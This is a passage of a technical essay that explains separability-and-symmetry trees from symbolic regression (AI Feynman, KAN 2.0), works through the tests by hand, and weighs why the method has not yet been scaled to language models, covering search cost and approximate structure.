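# Why separability-and-symmetry trees have not scaled to high-dimensional models such as language models

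## What separability-and-symmetry trees are and how they are computed

A separability-and-symmetry tree is a diagram that shows how the inputs of a mathematical function combine, group by group, to produce its output. The inputs are at the tips of the branches and the output is at the root. Where branches meet, the inputs below that point affect the rest of the function through a single number. Drawing the tree doesn't require a formula for the function, only the ability to evaluate the function, and usually its derivatives, at freely chosen points. The tree is built using separability tests, which check for groups of inputs that act independently of each other, and symmetry tests, which check for groups that affect the output only through one shared quantity.

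The method comes from symbolic regression, which uses a computer to search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) built tests for separability and symmetry into a program that recovered all 100 formulas in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, with between one and nine variables each. A neural network is also a function from numbers to numbers, so the same tests run on networks, and since 2024 a public software package has drawn trees for small ones. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a tree for a language model. There are several possible explanations. A language model may have too many possible groupings of inputs to test. The tests may require exact structure, while a trained network has only approximate structure. The inputs may be the wrong variables to group, or language may lack the structure that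 physics formulas have. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the tests check, which takes only fairly elementary calculus.

### Four kinds of structure

A split divides the inputs of a function f into two non-overlapping groups, A and B. A function can respect a split in several ways. In the table, g, h and F stand for functions of any form.

| Structure | Form | Signature |
|---|---|---|
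| Additive separability | f = g(A) + h(B) | Mixed second derivatives between A and B are zero |
| Multiplicative separability | f = g(A) × h(B) | The same, for the logarithm of the absolute value of f |
| Generalized separability | f = F(g(A) + h(B)) | The ratio of partial derivatives factorizes |
| Generalized symmetry | f = g(h(A), B) | The direction of the gradient in A does not depend on B |

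A restaurant bill is additively separable into food and drink, since the price of the wine doesn't affect how much the soup adds. The area of a rectangle is multiplicatively separable into its two sides. The diagonal of a rectangle with sides x and y, √(x² + y²), shows generalized separability because it applies one outer function, the square root, to the sum of an x part and a y part. The diagonal itself is neither a sum nor a product of an x part and a y part.

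According to *Interprebility 5*, a tutorial for the software package pykan, products inside an outer function belong to the same category as sums inside an outer function. For positive g and h, the product g × h equals exp(log g + log h), and the outer function can absorb the exponential.

Generalized symmetry is a weaker requirement. In a × √(1 + (b/c)²), one of the tutorial's examples, b and c matter only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the output unchanged. The word "symmetry" comes from physics, where it means a change that leaves something unaltered.

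Any function with generalized separability also has generalized symmetry, because F(g(A) + h(B)) depends on A only through the number g(A). The converse is false. For example, f = (x + y)z + z² has generalized symmetry in the group {x, y}, because x and y enter only through their sum, but f can't be written as F(g(x, y) + h(z)) for any F, g and h. Since symmetry is the most general of these properties, it makes sense for a tree-building procedure to test for it first and then check for stronger ones.

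### The tests

Additive separability has a test that needs no calculus at all. Pick a setting a for group A, a setting b for group B, and a reference setting c for each. If f = g(A) + h(B), then

f(a, b) = f(a, c) + f(c, b) − f(c, c).

The right-hand side expands to g(a) + h(c) + g(c) + h(b) − g(c) − h(c), which simplifies to g(a) + h(b). The four points are the corners of a rectangle, and the values at three corners determine the value at the fourth. For f = x² + 3y, with a = 2, b = 5 and c = 1 for both variables, the three known corners give 7 + 16 − 4 = 19, which equals f(2, 5). For f = xy, the same calculation gives 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, but the true value is 10. The difference of 4 is the part of the joint effect that x and y do not produce separately.

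As the rectangle shrinks, the mismatch divided by its area approaches the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y, which measures how the effect of x on the output changes as y changes. If the function is additively separable, this derivative is zero everywhere for any x in A and y in B. The converse also holds on a box-shaped range of inputs. If the derivative is zero everywhere for every such pair, the function is additively separable, because changing x has the same effect on the output at every value of y.

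With more inputs, one collects all the second derivatives in a square table, the Hessian, and looks for blocks of nonzero entries. The pykan tutorial does this for f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ at 100 random points. The six-by-six table has nonzero entries, all between 0.31 and 0.37, only where the row and column variables belong to the same product, so it shows the three groups (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and (x₅, x₆).

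To test whether f is a product, one runs the same derivative test on log|f|, because log|g × h| = log|g| + log|h|. The rectangle check also has a product version, f(a, b) = f(a, c) × f(c, b) / f(c, c). For f = xy with a = 2, b = 5 and c = 1, it correctly gives 2 × 5 / 1 = 10. Udrescu and Tegmark use this version, with the average of each variable over the data as the reference setting. They also test for a product plus a constant, because adding a constant makes the plain product test fail even though the product structure is still there.

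Generalized separability is harder to detect because the outer function F mixes the groups, and the mixed second derivative is then no longer zero. The trick is to make F cancel. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x = F′ × ∂g/∂x and ∂f/∂y = F′ × ∂h/∂y,

where x is in A, y is in B, and F′ is the slope of the outer function. Divide one by the other and F′ drops out, leaving (∂g/∂x) / (∂h/∂y). The numerator involves only A and the denominator only B, so the ratio is itself multiplicatively separable, and the product test applies to it. For the diagonal √(x² + y²) the ratio is x/y. In the tutorial, the function sin((x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)(x₅ + x₆)) fails the plain product test for its three pairs and passes the generalized one, because the sine is exactly the sort of outer wrapping that the ratio removes.

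The symmetry test uses the gradient of f with respect to A. This is the list of partial derivatives for the inputs in A, and one can picture it as an arrow that points in the direction in which f rises fastest when only A moves. If f = g(h(A), B), the chain rule gives

∇f = (∂g/∂h) × ∇h(A),

with both gradients taken over A. The factor ∂g/∂h is a single number. Changing B can stretch the arrow, shrink it or flip it, but cannot turn it onto another line. So one holds A fixed, varies B, and watches the direction. In f = (x + y)z + z² the gradient for {x, y} is (z, z), which lies along the diagonal whatever z is. For the wrong group, {x, z}, the gradient is (z, x + y + 2z), and it turns as y changes.

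*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this last test and describes the constant direction as a "smoking gun signature" of generalized symmetry. The test shows that a shared quantity exists before anyone knows what it is, so the slow search for a formula for h can wait until the test succeeds.

### From AI Feynman to the tree converter

Symbolic regression starts with only a table of data, but the tests require values of f at points that are not in the table. In Udrescu and Tegmark's example, one tests whether f depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference by adding the same constant to both and checking whether f changes. If one row has a difference of 1.61803, there is typically no other row with exactly that difference to compare it with.

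They fitted a neural network to the data and tested this surrogate in place of the unknown function. For each formula they generated 100,000 data points, trained the network on 80 percent and measured its error on the rest. The error was between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the typical size of f.

Because the surrogate is slightly wrong everywhere, no test on it returns exactly zero, so Udrescu and Tegmark set the thresholds for passing as multiples of the surrogate's error. The program accepts a split when the average mismatch in the rectangle check is less than ten times that error, and a symmetry when the mismatch is less than seven times that error. With more than two variables, it tries every subset of variables that might separate. When a split passes, the program divides the problem in two and starts again on each part.

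To find symmetry, this first version tested only the sum, difference, product and ratio of two variables. If one of these passed, it replaced the pair as a single new variable.

In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies depends on nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program first compared physical units, which reduced the nine variables to six dimensionless ratios. It then tested the surrogate and found that two pairs of these ratios affected the result only through their differences, which left four variables. Next, it split the function into two factors, one depending on the ratio of the masses and the other on the three position variables. A polynomial fit the mass factor directly and the position factor after the program took its reciprocal.

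Physics has many shared quantities beyond these four. In special relativity, for example, two velocities (as fractions of the speed of light) combine as (v₁ + v₂) / (1 + v₁v₂). The gradient test can detect this combination too. Given the formula for adding four velocities, the program of Udrescu and colleagues found that v₁ and v₂ entered only through this combination, and replaced them with one variable, v₁₂. It then found that v₁₂ and v₃ entered through the same combination, replaced those as well, and solved the remaining two-variable problem by brute force. These successive replacements already form a tree when drawn as a diagram.

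To run the gradient test, the program takes a data point, keeps its values for group A, and replaces its values for group B with those from a sample of other data points. At each resulting point, it computes the direction of the gradient. It then finds the line that best fits these directions and scores how far they scatter around it, with a score of zero when they all lie on the line. The group with the smallest median score over the data is the best candidate for a symmetry. Udrescu and colleagues capped the groups at three variables to save time.

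The second version also changed how the program chooses between possible decompositions. It measures the error of each on a common scale and pursues only the most accurate. For a proposed symmetry, it moves from a data point to another point where the shared quantity has the same value, and counts any change in f as error. For a proposed split, the error is the mismatch at the fourth corner of the rectangle. This strategy is greedy, meaning it never returns to a decomposition it has passed over. Without it, the program would have to follow exponentially many combinations.

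Both programs used structure as a means of finding a formula. In *KAN 2.0* (2024, later published in *Physical Review X*), Liu, Ma and colleagues treated the tree as a result in itself. The paper is mainly about the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN. An ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron) has a fixed nonlinear function at each unit and learns the weights on the connections between units. A KAN instead learns a separate function of one variable on each connection, and its units mostly just add their inputs.

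The tree converter in their package does not depend on this design. It accepts a formula written in Python, a KAN or an ordinary network, and uses only outputs and their derivatives with respect to inputs. It first tests pairs of inputs for symmetry, then larger groups, up to the full set. Smaller groups that pass are nested inside larger groups that pass, and this nesting determines the shape of the tree. The converter can then check each junction for separability or generalized separability and label it with the result.

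### A four-variable tree worked by hand

One of the functions on which Liu and colleagues tried the converter is small enough to do with pencil and paper:

f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)².

Write u for x₁² + x₂² and v for x₃² + x₄², so that f = u² + v². The four partial derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = 4x₁u, ∂f/∂x₂ = 4x₂u, ∂f/∂x₃ = 4x₃v, ∂f/∂x₄ = 4x₄v.

The first test is for symmetry in pairs of variables. For {x₁, x₂}, the gradient is 4u × (x₁, x₂). Its direction is that of the vector (x₁, x₂), which doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄, so the pair passes. The pair {x₃, x₄} passes for the same reason.

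The pair {x₁, x₃} has the gradient (4x₁u, 4x₃v), where u depends on x₂ and v depends on x₄. When x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the gradient from (4, 4), at 45 degrees, to (8, 4), at about 27 degrees. The gradient's direction therefore depends on x₂, so x₁ and x₃ do not act through a shared quantity. The other mixed pairs fail in the same way, and so does any group of three. For example, the gradient for {x₁, x₂, x₃} contains v, which depends on x₄.

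Next comes the question of how the two pairs combine. Differentiating again gives

∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = 8x₁x₂ and ∂²f/∂x₃∂x₄ = 8x₃x₄,

while the four mixed derivatives that cross between the pairs, such as ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₃, are all zero. The Hessian falls into two blocks, and the pairs add. The rectangle check agrees. With x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the function is 4 + 1 = 5. With the second pair at zero it is 4, with the first pair at zero it is 1, with everything at zero it is 0, and 4 + 1 − 0 = 5.

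That leaves the inside of each pair. Since 8x₁x₂ is not zero, x₁ and x₂ do not simply add. They do not multiply either, because the first term has the logarithm 2 log u, whose mixed second derivative is −8x₁x₂/u². The ratio of the partial derivatives, though, is 4x₁u / 4x₂u = x₁/x₂, a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. So the pair has generalized separability, and the finished tree looks like this:

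```
                    f
                    |
               (additive)
              /          \
   (generalized)        (generalized)
      /     \              /     \
    x₁       x₂          x₃       x₄
```

The tree records which inputs combine and what kind of combination it is, but not the exact formula at each junction, so it contains no squares. Recovering the formula requires fitting the pieces. For the left-hand pair, the ratio x₁/x₂ suggests x₁² + x₂² as the inner sum, and a one-variable fit then shows that the outer function is a square.

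A researcher without the formula could have measured the same derivatives numerically, instead of deriving them with algebra, and found the same tree. The method can therefore be applied to a network whose internal workings nobody has deciphered.

### Trees of trained networks

The showpiece in KAN 2.0 has eight variables, and consists of the four-variable function twice over with another layer of squaring:

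f = ((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + ((x₅² + x₆²)² + (x₇² + x₈²)²)².

The converter finds four pairs, then two groups of four, each containing two of the pairs, and then the whole. Liu and colleagues gave it the exact formula here, so the result shows that the procedure is sound but does not yet show that it works on learned functions.

The network experiments used two smaller functions, with trees drawn repeatedly while a KAN and an ordinary network trained on them. On the four-variable function from the worked example, both networks started with wrong trees and ended with the right one, after going through different intermediate stages.

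The other function was sin(x₁) / √(x₂² + x₃²). In the correct tree, x₁ multiplies a junction of x₂ and x₃. Early in training, the trees from both networks had all three inputs multiplying independently. The formula has less structure than that, because 1/√(x₂² + x₃²) can't be written as a product of an x₂ part and an x₃ part. Both trees became correct as the fit improved. According to the paper, the result could vary with the random starting point and the thresholds.

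A tree describes the function that the network currently computes, which may not be the one it should compute. In the second case, the half-trained network had a very tidy tree that did not match the formula but, as far as the tests showed, matched the network. This is a nuisance for anyone trying to recover a law of physics, but it is what someone inspecting the network would want.

Liu and colleagues also used a tree to help recover a formula. They trained a large KAN on the formula qvB/m and extracted a tree from the network. The tree showed that the formula is a product of four factors, one for each variable. They then built this structure into a second KAN, trained it, and read the formula off its curves.

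People had good reason to hope that these trees would be useful for more than physics formulas. Checking an eight-input function at every combination of ten settings per input takes 100 million tests. If the function has the eight-variable tree above, it consists of seven junctions that each combine two numbers. Testing ten settings of each number then takes 100 tests per junction, or 700 in all. An exact split also guarantees something about cases that nobody has tried. If f = g(A) + h(B), no unusual combination of A and B can produce an effect that the two parts do not already show separately.

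In 2020, Udrescu and colleagues suggested that symbolic regression could replace some black-box networks with simple, accurate formulas that people could examine for unacceptable bias. They wrote that powerful future AI "is probably safer if we understand aspects of how it works". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts, still have this ambition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope as being able to "read a neural network the way we read a computer program".

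Liu and colleagues expected a KAN to stay interpretable only "when the network scale is relatively small", because the combined effect of very many curves is unreadable even when each curve is readable. They thought tree conversion and similar tools could raise this limit, and left larger problems to future work. Their examples came almost entirely from physics.

### What the inputs of a language model would be

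A language model is also a function from numbers to numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists repeatedly, moving information between positions in the text. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

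The natural choice for f is then a single logit, such as the score for "rum" after the words "The old sailor drank the". The choice of inputs is less obvious, but one option is the tokens themselves. Tokens are categories, so f has no derivative with respect to them, but the rectangle check still works. For example, A could be the adjective and B the noun, with "young" and "nurse" as the reference settings. If the two words acted additively on the logit, the score with "old sailor" would equal the score with "old nurse" plus the score with "young sailor" minus the score with "young nurse". Any difference is an interaction between the two words.

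The inputs could instead be the numbers in the embeddings, which do allow derivatives. A prompt of a thousand tokens, with four thousand numbers per token, would then have four million inputs, while the law of gravitation has nine. One could also start partway through the model and use its activations as inputs, or use features, the meaningful quantities that researchers extract from activations. Turner and colleagues combine several of these choices. They trained a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer and broke it down into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Their method uses the model's weights and does not test for splits.

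Other current work pursues the same aim as the trees by different methods. SymTorch, a toolkit for symbolic regression on networks, can wrap a single layer of a larger model and search directly for a formula that approximates it, without first building a tree. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network's individual neurons and reports that they are more predictable and can be described more concisely than most of the field had assumed.

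## The case that there are too many splits to test

The simplest explanation for the missing trees is that there are too many possible splits to test. Each of n inputs can go on either side of a split, which gives 2^n assignments. Swapping the sides doesn't change the split, and an empty side doesn't count, so there are 2^(n−1) − 1 two-way splits. There are even more trees. A tree with k − 1 inputs has 2k − 3 places where a kth input can attach, so the number of binary trees on n inputs is 1 × 3 × 5 × ... × (2n − 3), written (2n−3)!!.

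| Inputs | Two-way splits | Binary trees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 127 | 135,135 |
| 20 | 524,287 | about 8 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10^300 | about 4 × 10^2,863 |

A prompt of 60 tokens, or two to three sentences, has about 6 × 10^17 splits. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take 18,000 years, and a computer twice as fast could handle a prompt only one token longer in the same time. Each test on a language model also requires running the model several times.

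Suppose also that a failed test rules out only the split it tests. Then no ordering of the tests can help, and a researcher who has tried a trillion splits of a 1,000-token prompt has learned almost nothing about the rest. If the search were like this, nobody would draw a tree for a language model, even if the model split neatly.

### What the existing programs search

Udrescu and Tegmark's published separability code searches this way. An outer loop runs through the possible group sizes, an inner loop runs through every group of that size, and the program returns the first split whose error falls below the threshold. The law of gravitation has nine variables and so only 255 splits, which means the running time hardly matters. The search takes longest when the function doesn't split at all, because the loops then run to the end.

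Udrescu and colleagues, who built these tests, treated the same count as a practical limit. AI Feynman 2.0 caps symmetry groups at three variables because, they write, "we do not wish to consider all 2^n subsets".

The tree converter's code instead uses a greedy search, although the description by Liu and colleagues, in which groups grow from pairs to the full set, sounds exhaustive. A walkthrough on the Chinese programming site CSDN reproduces the code. The converter starts with one input, goes through the others in order, and keeps each one that passes the symmetry test together with the inputs collected so far. At the end of the list, it starts a new group from the leftovers. It then treats the finished groups as single units and repeats the process until a round merges nothing.

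On the eight-variable function from KAN 2.0, this takes 20 symmetry tests (not counting the group of all eight inputs, which passes automatically). An exhaustive search would test all 246 groups of two to seven inputs. For 1,000 inputs, one round takes at most 499,500 tests. The only public software that draws these trees never runs the exponential search, so the exponential number of groups can't be the reason it hasn't been applied to language models.

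The shortcut has a price, though. Take

f = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄)x₅ + x₅²,

with all inputs positive. The first four inputs affect f only through the bracket, so they form a symmetric group. But no two of them form a symmetric group on their own, and neither do any three. For x₁ and x₂, for example, the ratio of the partial derivatives is x₂/(x₁ + x₃), which changes with x₃. The converter builds groups by adding one unit at a time, so it never gets past the first pair, and it draws a flat tree with all five inputs meeting at one junction. The limit of three variables in AI Feynman 2.0 hides the same group. It looks as if one must choose between an impossible search and an unreliable one, but there are procedures that avoid both.

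### Pairs are enough for sums

For exact additive structure, one failed test rules out slightly more than half of all splits. If x₁ and x₂ interact, meaning their mixed second derivative is not zero everywhere, then no additive split can put them on opposite sides, which eliminates 2^(n−2) splits.

So it is enough to test pairs. The inputs form a graph in which two inputs are linked if they interact. The graph's connected components, which are groups of inputs joined by chains of links, are the finest additive groups. Inputs in different components have zero mixed derivatives, so f is a sum of one function per component. A component can't be split further, because any split would separate two inputs that interact. In f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅, the links are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5, so the components are {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄, x₅}. The inputs x₁ and x₃ don't interact directly, but they are in the same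 component because both interact with x₂.

A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs to test. Multiplicative separability takes the same number of tests, run on the logarithm of |f|. If derivatives are available, even less computation is needed. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients when a network trains, can produce a whole row of the Hessian with a few times the computation of running f once, and a thousand such rows cover every pair at one point.

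Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics*, tested pairs of variables for interaction in a working system called PhyE2E. They fitted a neural network to 200 data points, computed the mixed second derivative for each pair at every point, and counted a pair as non-interacting if the median size was below a threshold. They repeated this for ten possible outer functions, including the square root. One of their examples is the formula m√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²), whose square is m²B₁² + m²B₂² + m²B₃². In the square, each B interacts with m but not with the other B's, so grouping variables by connected components would put all four in one group.

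PhyE2E can split the variables further because it lets groups overlap. It starts with one group containing every variable. For each pair that doesn't interact, it replaces any group containing both variables with two copies, each missing one of the pair. In this example, the result is {m, B₁}, {m, B₂} and {m, B₃}, and the program can search for a formula in each group separately. Mistakes about which variables interact can make these groups wrong. Ying and colleagues report that about 5 percent of the decompositions on their synthetic test set were completely wrong, even with the better method of detecting interactions.

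Allowing groups to overlap can also bring the exponential count back. Consider the product (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) ... (x₉₉₉ + x₁₀₀₀), where the only pairs that don't interact are the two inputs within each bracket. The copying rule, applied directly to this product, produces 2^500 groups, one for each term of the expanded product, while a tree needs only 500 sums and one multiplication. Recombining the pieces can take a lot of computation even with a moderate number of groups, because the formula that Ying and colleagues use has a term for every non-empty subset of the groups. Twenty groups give more than a million terms. Searching for non-overlapping groups, which a tree requires, takes less computation.

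### Functions of a thousand variables

Researchers in large-scale black-box optimization try to minimize functions whose formulas they don't have. The field's standard test functions have about 1,000 variables. Researchers look for additive groups because if a function is a sum of separate parts, they can minimize each part on its own, which is much easier.

Differential grouping applies the rectangle check to each pair of variables. If all the pairs share a single reference point, 1,000 variables require 500,501 evaluations: one at the reference point, 1,000 with one variable changed, and 499,500 with two changed.

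Recursive differential grouping needs fewer tests because it checks one variable against all the others together. If the rectangle check finds no interaction, the method moves on to the next variable. If it finds one, the method divides the others into two halves and tests each half. About ten halvings are enough to single out one partner among 1,000. A fully separable function of 1,000 variables needs one group test per variable, and each test takes three new evaluations, so the total is about 3,000. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019) is part of this effort to reduce the computation the search requires.

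Evaluating a language model 500,501 times on a 1,000-token prompt means processing about half a billion tokens. This is an ordinary computing job, since developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

With exact arithmetic, a mismatch in the pairwise test proves that two variables interact, but variables can also interact without producing a mismatch at the tested points. Testing whole groups can also miss interactions because their effects can cancel. In x₁(x₂ − x₃), raising x₂ and x₃ by the same amount doesn't change the output, so x₁ appears not to interact with the pair even though it interacts with each of them.

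Differential grouping can also return a correct answer that doesn't help split the function. The Rosenbrock function, a standard test in optimization, is a sum of terms that each link a variable to the next one. With 1,000 variables, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs interact, about 0.2 percent, but these links form a chain from the first variable to the last, so the method correctly puts all 1,000 in one group. It also tests only for plain sums, so it misses sums inside an outer function.

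Rare combinations are a more serious difficulty. Suppose each of 20 inputs is either on or off, and f is 1 if all 20 are on and 0 otherwise. Every pair interacts, but the rectangle check for a pair detects this only when the other 18 inputs are all on. With random settings, that happens once in 262,144 tries. With 1,000 inputs, random testing would practically never find the interaction. Choosing pairs more cleverly can't solve this, because a function that is zero at every point tested can't be distinguished from a constant. The number of tests needed grows exponentially because of the number of input settings, not the number of splits. SPEX, a method for finding interactions in prompts, avoids much of this testing by assuming that only a few combinations matter.

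### Groups that act through one number

Generalized symmetry looks harder to find than additive separability because a symmetric group of variables does not always contain a smaller symmetric group, as the five-variable example shows. Finding it still doesn't require a search through groups.

The symmetry test depends only on the direction of the gradient, which is determined by the ratios between the partial derivatives fᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. So a group A is symmetric exactly when, for any two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ in A, the ratio fᵢ/fⱼ doesn't change with any input xₖ outside A (assuming the derivatives aren't zero).

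This condition involves only three inputs at a time and leads directly to a procedure for finding the smallest symmetric group that contains a given pair of inputs. The procedure starts with the pair and adds every input on which the ratio of their partial derivatives depends. It then takes the ratio of each new input's derivative to that of the first input, adds every input this ratio depends on, and repeats until it finds no new inputs. The result is the smallest such group because any symmetric group that contains the pair must also contain every input the procedure adds.

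In the five-variable example, the procedure starts with x₁ and x₂. The ratio of their partial derivatives is x₂/(x₁ + x₃), which adds x₃. The ratio for x₁ and x₃ is x₂/(x₂ + x₄), which adds x₄. The ratio for x₁ and x₄ is x₂/x₃, which adds no new variable. The factor x₅ cancels every time, so the procedure stops at {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}, the group that the greedy converter misses.

Each pair has a ratio, and one must check each ratio against every other input. That makes n(n−1)(n−2)/2 tests, on the order of n³, or about 499 million for 1,000 inputs. Few of them require running the model again, because the quotient rule gives

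∂(fᵢ/fⱼ)/∂xₖ = (fᵢₖfⱼ − fᵢfⱼₖ) / fⱼ²,

where fᵢₖ is the mixed second derivative for xᵢ and xₖ. Everything on the right-hand side is already in the gradient and the Hessian. So a thousand Hessian rows per point are enough for this procedure too, and the 499 million tests are just arithmetic on stored numbers.

Testing the four million embedding numbers of a long prompt would require four million Hessian rows, each from a pass over a thousand tokens. Computing these rows at one input point would take roughly as much computation as training the model on ten billion tokens. A frontier developer could do this, although storing the values for 8 trillion distinct pairs would be awkward. Treating each token's numbers as one block would reduce the count to 499,500 pairs of blocks.

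The economist Wassily Leontief published the ratio condition in 1947. In economics, f is the utility a consumer gets from a basket of goods, and fᵢ/fⱼ is the rate at which the consumer would trade one good for another. If the rate at which someone would swap apples for pears doesn't depend on how much petrol they buy, and the same is true for every pair of fruits and every good that isn't fruit, then fruit affects utility through a single number. Economists call this weak separability. The software library PrefGraph has two tests for it, a fast approximate one and an exact one that solves a system of nonlinear inequalities in prices and quantities. Economists need these indirect tests because they see only what people buy and can't evaluate utility at points they choose, whereas someone with access to a language model can run it on inputs they choose.

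In 1968 another economist, W. M. Gorman, studied two such groups that overlap without either containing the other. He showed that if every input always makes some difference to the output, then their union, their overlap and the two leftover pieces are also symmetric groups. Within the union, the three pieces combine as a sum inside an outer function. For example, if {x, y} and {y, z} are symmetric groups, then x, y and z affect the output through a sum a(x) + b(y) + c(z).

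Gorman's theorem also answers another version of the counting argument, that a function can have too many symmetric groups to list. The sum x₁ + x₂ + ... + x₁₀₀₀ has about 10^301 of them, since any set of inputs is one. But overlapping groups occur only where pieces add inside an outer function, so a single junction with 1,000 branches represents them all. In general, any symmetric group is a union of the smallest groups that the closure procedure finds from pairs, and 1,000 inputs give at most 499,500 of those.

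### When no interaction is exactly zero

The reply to the counting argument has so far assumed exact structure. In a trained network, though, every pair of inputs probably interacts at least slightly. Every dot is then linked to every other dot in one connected component, and the task changes from finding a split that works to finding the one that has the least error. A defender of the counting argument can fairly say that all 5 × 10^300 candidates then have to be considered again, because each split now has a score instead of being simply right or wrong.

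The score is simple when f is a sum of products aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For a given split, the best additive approximation keeps the products within each group and drops those that cross between groups. Its mean squared error is the sum of aᵢⱼ² over the dropped products. If the link between inputs i and j has weight aᵢⱼ², this error is the total weight of the links that the split cuts.

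Finding the split with the smallest total is the minimum cut problem, which has fast exact solutions. One of them treats links as pipes whose capacities are the weights. The greatest flow from one input to another equals the smallest total capacity of any cut that separates them. So one can fix an input, calculate the greatest flow from it to each of the others, and keep the smallest cut found. Other algorithms take on the order of n³ steps for n inputs, or about a billion for 1,000 inputs, which a computer can do in seconds. Interactions among three or more inputs make the calculation more complicated, but finding the split with the smallest loss still takes only on the order of n³ evaluations of the loss.

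The minimum cut is often not very informative. Suppose six inputs form two triangles, with weights of 10 inside each triangle and 1 between any two inputs from different triangles. Separating the triangles cuts nine links with a total weight of 9, while cutting off a single input cuts links with a total weight of 23, so the minimum cut separates the triangles. If the weights between x₆ and the other two inputs in its triangle drop from 10 to 2, cutting off x₆ alone has a total weight of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the minimum cut isolates x₆ and leaves the other five together.

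This problem gets worse with size. If every pair among 1,000 inputs interacts with weight 1, separating one input from the rest removes interactions with a total weight of 999, while splitting the set in half removes 250,000. A tree built from such cuts tends to separate inputs one at a time, and each step leaves a remainder nearly as complicated as before.

The natural remedy is to require groups of equal or similar size. But the flow calculation then no longer works, because it uses the capacity of the links and not the number of inputs on each side. Finding the cut into equal halves with the least total capacity is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows one.

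This is the best surviving version of the case, but it matters less than it might seem, because inspecting a model requires only a good balanced split, and approximate methods are fast. Spectral partitioning, for instance, lets each input have a position on a line instead of forcing it to one side. Finding the best positions means finding an eigenvector of an n-by-n matrix, which again takes on the order of n³ steps. Dividing the line in the middle then gives a balanced split. This split may not be optimal, but one can calculate its loss and decide whether it is acceptable.

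### What greedy search can miss

Building a whole tree takes a series of splits. Udrescu and colleagues report that with the greedy strategy of AI Feynman 2.0, the running time grows "roughly linearly with n". A function of n inputs can undergo at most n − 1 successive two-way splits, so a search that never backtracks makes at most that many choices. This bound leaves out the time needed to find the candidates for each choice. AI Feynman 2.0 reuses the first program's separability test, which goes through all subsets of the inputs, so the linear growth can't hold for large n unless something like the pairwise procedure replaces that loop.

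Following one path is fairly safe when the structure is exact. Without the help of physical units, the first program needed six successive simplifications for the law of gravitation. It replaced three pairs of coordinates with their differences, combined the gravitational constant with one mass and then with the other, and finally made a split. Udrescu and Tegmark write that each such reduction is "virtually guaranteed to be a step in the right direction". Gorman's theorem helps explain why. When a program replaces a symmetric group with one variable, any other symmetric group either remains intact or overlaps with the first. If they overlap, the program can still find the leftover piece and the union. The tree in the five-variable example is flat because the list of candidates was poor, not because the program chose wrongly among good ones.

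When the structure is only approximate, a program that picks the best-looking split at each step can go wrong. Two splits may have almost the same error, and small inaccuracies in the surrogate can decide which one the program follows. A slightly better first split can also lead to pieces that split badly later on, and a program that never returns to a rejected decomposition can't correct the mistake. If the loss is just the total weight of the cut links, repeatedly making the lowest-weight cut until there are k groups loses less than twice as much as the best division into k groups. AI Feynman 2.0, which chooses among sums, products and symmetries at every step, has no comparable guarantee. A partial safeguard is to keep the best ten or hundred partial trees at each step instead of one, which multiplies the running time only by about that number.

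## The case that the tests break on approximate structure

Every test in the method checks whether some quantity, such as a mixed derivative, is exactly zero. A formula can produce exact zeros, but a trained network almost never does, because training stops when the network is roughly right. The mixed derivatives of a roughly additive function are small in most places and zero in hardly any. If this explanation is correct, trees have been limited to physics formulas because the tests work only on near-perfect copies of a formula, which language models are not.

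Liu and colleagues warn that their tree converter relies on second derivatives, although the network learned only from values. Their example is a function with a ripple added, f(x) + ε sin(x/ε). As ε shrinks, the ripple flattens, but its second derivative, −sin(x/ε)/ε, grows without limit. With ε = 0.001, the values never differ by more than 0.001, while the second derivatives differ by up to 1,000. This ripple depends only on x, so it leaves the mixed derivatives unchanged, but adding ε sin((x + y)/ε) would change the mixed derivative of x and y by just as much. A sum of separate functions of x and y would then appear inseparable. Liu and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, but say that the method needs smooth functions.

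### Why second derivatives are worse than values

Milder ripples are common. Suppose a surrogate's error is a wave of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.2 units. Each differentiation multiplies the wave's height by 2π/0.2, or about 31, so the slope is wrong by up to 0.03 and the second derivative by up to 1. If the function's own second derivatives are also about 1, the surrogate is useless for the tests even though its values are accurate to within 0.001.

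Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, found this pattern in fits to physics formulas. If the error is a wave with one main wavelength, the slope error should equal the square root of the product of the value error and the second-derivative error. In the example above, that is √(0.001 × 1), or about 0.03. In 356 of the 360 fits, the measured slope error was within a factor of two of the value this formula predicts.

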